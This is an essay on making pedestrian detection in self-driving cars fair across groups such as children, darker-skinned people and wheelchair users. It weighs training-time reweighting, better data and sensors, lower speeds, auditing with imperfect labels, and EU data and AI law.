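An engineer could follow the ban on weighing personal features at run time but get around it during training. Suppose a neural network learns to plan manoeuvres from simulated crashes, and the engineer makes each injury to a child count three times as much as an injury to an adult. In one scene, swerving left gives a child a risk of 0.3 and swerving right gives an adult a risk of 0.6. A network trained without the extra weight goes left. With the weight, the child's risk counts as 0.9, so the network goes right. The network has learned to steer away from small bodies and towards large ones, even though the finished software contains no line about age.

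The objection succeeds against this planner. The car would change its choice if the child and the adult swapped places, so its choice depends on personal features, which the rule forbids. This is true even though the engineer introduced the weight a year earlier. The third step of the argument should therefore say that group data may shape training only if the finished system makes the same choice in an unavoidable accident regardless of who stands where.

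A detector trained with extra weight on children can meet that condition. When it detects both people, the planner receives two boxes and no information about age. A detector trained without the extra weight is more likely to fail it, because a car that has missed the child may steer straight at the child when it would not steer at an adult in the same place. Ordinary training isn't neutral either, because it gives each example equal weight. In the street images that Wilson and colleagues used, this gave lighter-skinned people up to 3.5 times as much influence on the detector as darker-skinned people.

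Part of the objection survives. Suppose retraining cuts the miss rate for children from 40 to 30 per cent but raises it for adults from 20 to 22 per cent. Among 30 children and 970 adults, the car would miss 3 fewer children and about 19 more adults. The engineer has then traded one group's safety for another's, although nobody knew who the victims would be. The ethics commission accepted general programming on condition that it reduces everyone's risk, which suggests a limit on retraining too. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, state such a limit formally. If *h* is the corrected model, *h*₀ the ordinary one and *R* the average error, they require

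R(h | A = a) ≤ R(h₀ | A = a) for every group a.

Removing all information about age from the network, as a stricter critic might want, is hard. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports that, in experiments on chest X-rays, two popular methods for erasing demographic information failed at all eight strengths tried, and that gaps between groups sometimes closed only because diagnosis got worse. Even if erasure worked, the detector's box would still show a pedestrian's height, which is a clue to age. Swapping people in a simulator is a better test of compliance than searching the network for traces of age.

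### Giving one group more weight in training

None of the following remedies needs group data at run time.

| Remedy | Criterion it serves | Who bears the cost | Where it needs group data |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on one group | Equal opportunity | The developer, and other groups if their miss rates rise | Training and audit |
| Balanced or synthetic data | Equal opportunity | The developer and the people filmed | Data collection and audit |
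| Thermal cameras and lidar | Equal opportunity, if the worst-detected group gains most | Buyers and passengers | Audit |
| Training for the worst-off without labels | Minimax group fairness | People the detector already finds easily | Audit |
| Lower speed where detection is weak | Equal injury rates per encounter | Passengers and traffic behind | Audit |

Wilson and colleagues tried the first remedy in 2019. They multiplied the penalty for errors on darker-skinned people by 2, 3, 5 or 10, trained the detector ten times at each setting and averaged the results. These are the average precision scores on the strict test, which requires an overlap of 0.75 between boxes:

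| Weight on darker-skinned people | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

Tripling the weight raised the score by 4.8 points for darker-skinned people and by 3.6 for lighter-skinned people, so improving one group's score did not lower the other's. Higher weights did not improve the scores further. Each group's improvement is well outside the random variation between training runs, but the 1.2-point fall in the gap between the groups is not. All the scores for darker-skinned people also come from the same 100 individuals.

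The gain for lighter-skinned people is odd. One plausible reason is that the extra weight made people as a whole count for more in training, compared with cars and background. Raising the weight on both groups would have tested this, but Wilson and colleagues varied the weight on only one group.

Recent work in other fields suggests caution. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) reports that weighting by skin-tone category sometimes weakened a strong link between skin tone and accuracy, but could make matters worse in models where the link was already weak.

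Tan and colleagues compared thirteen methods with a carefully tuned ordinary model on seven image datasets, mostly of faces and skin. None of the tasks was pedestrian detection. The most reliable method was RandAugment, which applies random distortions to the training images. It improved results for both groups on all seven datasets, and no other method did so on more than four. RandAugment wasn't designed for fairness and uses no group labels. Resampling, which balances the data by changing how often each group appears in training, helped both groups on two datasets and harmed both on two others.

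In Tan and colleagues' own averages, RandAugment slightly widened the performance gap between groups on five of the seven datasets, although they describe it as consistently improving parity. Both groups gained, and the better-off group often gained more. Such gains would still help pedestrians, since fewer people in each group would go undetected, but a company that needed to close a gap could not rely on RandAugment to do it.

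### Better data and other sensors

Adding people to the training data helps most when they were missing from it. In tests of face detectors, *WIDER-FAIR* found that leaving Black faces out of training widened the disparity more than leaving out any other ethnic group. Data on wheelchair users have barely existed. *PMMA* (2026) describes its dataset, from Polytechnique Montréal, as the first known public collection showing people outdoors with a range of mobility aids, such as wheelchairs, walkers and canes. Developers can now at least train and test on these images.

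Developers can also add synthetic examples of people who are underrepresented in the training data. *RareBoost3D* (2025) added synthetic lidar scans to real ones and improved results for rare classes, including people and bicycles, by 3 to 10 per cent. It put all pedestrians in a single class, so the experiment doesn't show whether results improved as much for children as for adults. Synthetic data works better as a supplement to real data than as a replacement. *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which inserts virtual pedestrians into real German street scenes, notes that models trained only on synthetic images do far worse on real ones.

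Extra data is hardest to generate well for the groups that need it most. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), on predicting injuries in automated vehicle crashes, warns that artificial examples can misrepresent a group when there are very few real ones to imitate, and that few studies check them before training. If a developer filmed five wheelchair users and generated 5,000 more from that footage, the detector might learn to recognise only those five people's wheelchairs.

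Thermal cameras are a promising way to improve detection at night. According to *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026), combining sensors has raised detection accuracy, but each vehicle then needs extra hardware, and the sensors must be calibrated together. Some researchers avoid that expense by using thermal images only to train a detector that then needs just an ordinary camera. The gains the paper describes are for pedestrians in general. Nobody yet seems to have measured whether thermal cameras or lidar narrow the detection gaps between children and adults or between women and men, so a company should not advertise them as a fairness measure without testing that.

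### Training for a group that nobody has labelled

Developers often have no group labels at all. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, found a way to protect small groups without them. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on each example. Their method instead minimises the average of

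max(loss − η, 0)²,

where η is a threshold that the developer sets. Take four people with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.1, and set η at 0.5. The first two contribute nothing and the others contribute 0.16 and 0.36, so training concentrates on the people the model handles worst. If a group does badly, its members will be among them, whether or not anyone has named the group.

The method comes with a guarantee. For every group that makes up at least a share α of the data,

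average loss of the group ≤ C × √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²) + η, where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1).

The multiplier *C* is 5.7 for a group that makes up 20 per cent of the data and about 46 for one that makes up 3 per cent, roughly the share of children in Li and colleagues' street images. For a group that small, the guaranteed limit on loss is so high that it provides very little protection.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on software that suggests the next word as people type. They asked online workers to copy tweets in African-American English or in standard American English. For the African-American English tweets, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of workers willing to keep using the software from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for standard American English, the majority dialect.

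They also worried about a feedback loop. People whom a system serves badly stop using it, so the next version learns from fewer of them and serves them even worse. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each, and after 500 rounds of ordinary training almost no data came from one of them. Similarly, if wheelchair users avoided roads with robotaxis, the cars would film fewer of them, and later detectors would have fewer examples to learn from.

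The main weakness is that high losses don't always belong to a disadvantaged group. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, that the "worst-off group" may consist mostly of misclassified examples. Wilson and colleagues found that some boxes labelled as people in their street images contained no one. This method would train a detector to prioritize finding people in those boxes. Hashimoto and colleagues themselves consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and criminal justice, because the groups it protects may not match the groups that suffer discrimination.

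Later researchers have tried to identify the neglected groups more precisely, for example by training a second model to find the kinds of people on whom the first does badly. Others use group labels where they have them. GroupDRO, a well-known example, minimises the loss of the worst-off labelled group, but in Tan and colleagues' comparison it left both groups worse off than ordinary training on five of the seven test sets. Training for the worst-off group doesn't guarantee that it benefits, so a developer who uses any of these methods still needs to audit the model with real group labels.

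### Driving slowly where detection is weak

A company can act on an audit without changing the detector. Suppose tests show that, on streets lined with parked cars, a detector reliably finds adults from 20 metres away but children only from 12. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 0.8 g can stop within 20 metres at speeds up to 51 km/h, but within 12 metres only at speeds up to 37 km/h. If it drives no faster than 37 km/h on all such streets, it can stop in time for both adults and children.

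The car can apply the slower speed using a map and a speed limit, without classifying the people on the pavement. The change delays passengers and the drivers behind by about 27 seconds per kilometre. No pedestrian is worse off, and the company can introduce it in days, whereas collecting pictures of children takes much longer. The company should therefore lower the speed before it introduces the other remedies, which can later justify raising it again.

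### Guessed labels and small groups

All these remedies depend on an audit, and auditors have to guess who belongs to which group. Wilson and colleagues asked three online workers to judge whether the person in each of 4,979 large images had lighter or darker skin. Two of the three agreed for only 3,513 images. The skin-tone comparison excluded the other 29 per cent, which probably included many people in shadow or partly hidden, who are also hard to detect. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with fog. They considered simulated fog unrealistic, but real fog makes it hard to judge a pedestrian's age or sex.

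Wrong labels can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose a detector misses 40 per cent of 300 children and 20 per cent of 9,700 adults, and labelling software mistakes 10 per cent of the children for adults and 3 per cent of the adults for children. The group labelled "children" will then contain 270 children and 291 adults. If the mistakes are random, the miss rates measured in an audit will be about 30 per cent for "children" and 20 per cent for "adults". The gap will appear half its true size, although the software labelled nearly 97 per cent of people correctly. Mislabelled outsiders distort a group's measured miss rate more easily when the group is small.

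Estimates for small groups also have wide margins of error, and combining features makes the groups smaller. Li and colleagues had about 70 children in their night images. If 22 per cent of them had darker skin, as in the skin-tone labels, that would be about 16 children. A miss rate of 63 per cent among 16 children could be off by 24 percentage points in either direction, so their data can't show whether darker-skinned children are at special risk at night.

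Researchers can avoid labelling individuals by using information about places. Sudhakar and colleagues worked out neighbourhood income from GPS coordinates, which were available for 68 per cent of their images. This method can show that a detector works badly in certain areas, but it reveals little about particular groups of people, because a wealthy area also contains cleaners and schoolchildren.

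### European data law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. According to *Article 4a*, on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, these include racial or ethnic origin and health, but not age or sex. A company therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis to label identifiable pedestrians as children or women. Labelling someone as a wheelchair user probably records health data, and labelling skin tone may reveal ethnic origin. The law thus makes it easier to use data on age, where the evidence of unequal detection is strongest, than on disability, where there is hardly any evidence.

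Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception that let providers of "high-risk" AI systems use special categories of data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, replaced that paragraph with a wider exception in a new Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and organisations that use AI systems. The European Commission had proposed allowing such processing where it was "necessary", but Parliament and the Council insisted on "strictly necessary", according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

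Some of the conditions would be awkward for anyone testing a pedestrian detector. Synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the poor performance of detectors trained only on synthetic images would help to show that it is. No other party may have access to the sensitive data, so an outside auditor could not check the labels. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, even though each new version of the software needs a new test.

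Carmakers may not be able to use the exception. For high-risk AI in products listed in Section B of the Act's first annex, which includes vehicles, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply. These don't include the duty to examine training data for bias or the permission in Article 4a. A carmaker could argue that bias correction is a substantial public interest under the preamble, which doesn't exclude vehicles, but the word "only" makes this argument weak. By contrast, AI systems for triaging emergency patients are on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and their providers will have to check for bias from 2 December 2027.

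The Act affects vehicles indirectly. Articles 102 to 112 include amendments to vehicle law that require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new rules on AI in vehicles. The Commission could use those rules to require miss rates by group. Article 60a lets countries permit real-world tests of AI in vehicles but doesn't require anyone to compare groups. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

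A carmaker can recruit wheelchair users, obtain their explicit consent and film them on a test track. This is slower than labelling passers-by, but it produces accurate labels, and the participants can explain how they cross a road.

### When the car has to recognise a child

In some situations, though fewer than one might expect, the car can protect people equally only if it recognises their personal features while it is driving. A car doesn't need to recognise that someone is old or disabled to wait while they cross slowly, since it can detect that they are still in the road. Recognition matters when a feature predicts something that hasn't happened yet, such as a child's sudden step off the kerb.

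Suppose a car has to pass between a child on one kerb and an adult on the other, with two metres of clearance to divide between them. These are invented risks of a collision per million passes:

| Clearance | Child | Adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre each | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 metres for the child, 0.5 for the adult | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the car leaves the child and the adult equal space, the child faces 20 times the adult's risk. Equalizing their risk would require the car to identify which of them is the child, and would raise the adult's risk from 0.2 to 1. The car should therefore slow down first, which makes both safer, and move towards the adult only if the child is still in much more danger. The German duty of special care towards children supports this, and the ban on weighing personal features doesn't yet apply.

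The software will sometimes mistake a child for an adult, which removes the child's extra protection. Mistaking a short adult for a child only gives the adult more room than they need, so the software should treat a person as a child even when the classification is far from certain. It should use that classification only to set speed and clearance. An inspector can check this by swapping the child and the adult in a simulator. The car should move over for the child in ordinary driving, but the swap should not change its maneuver once it can no longer avoid endangering one of them.
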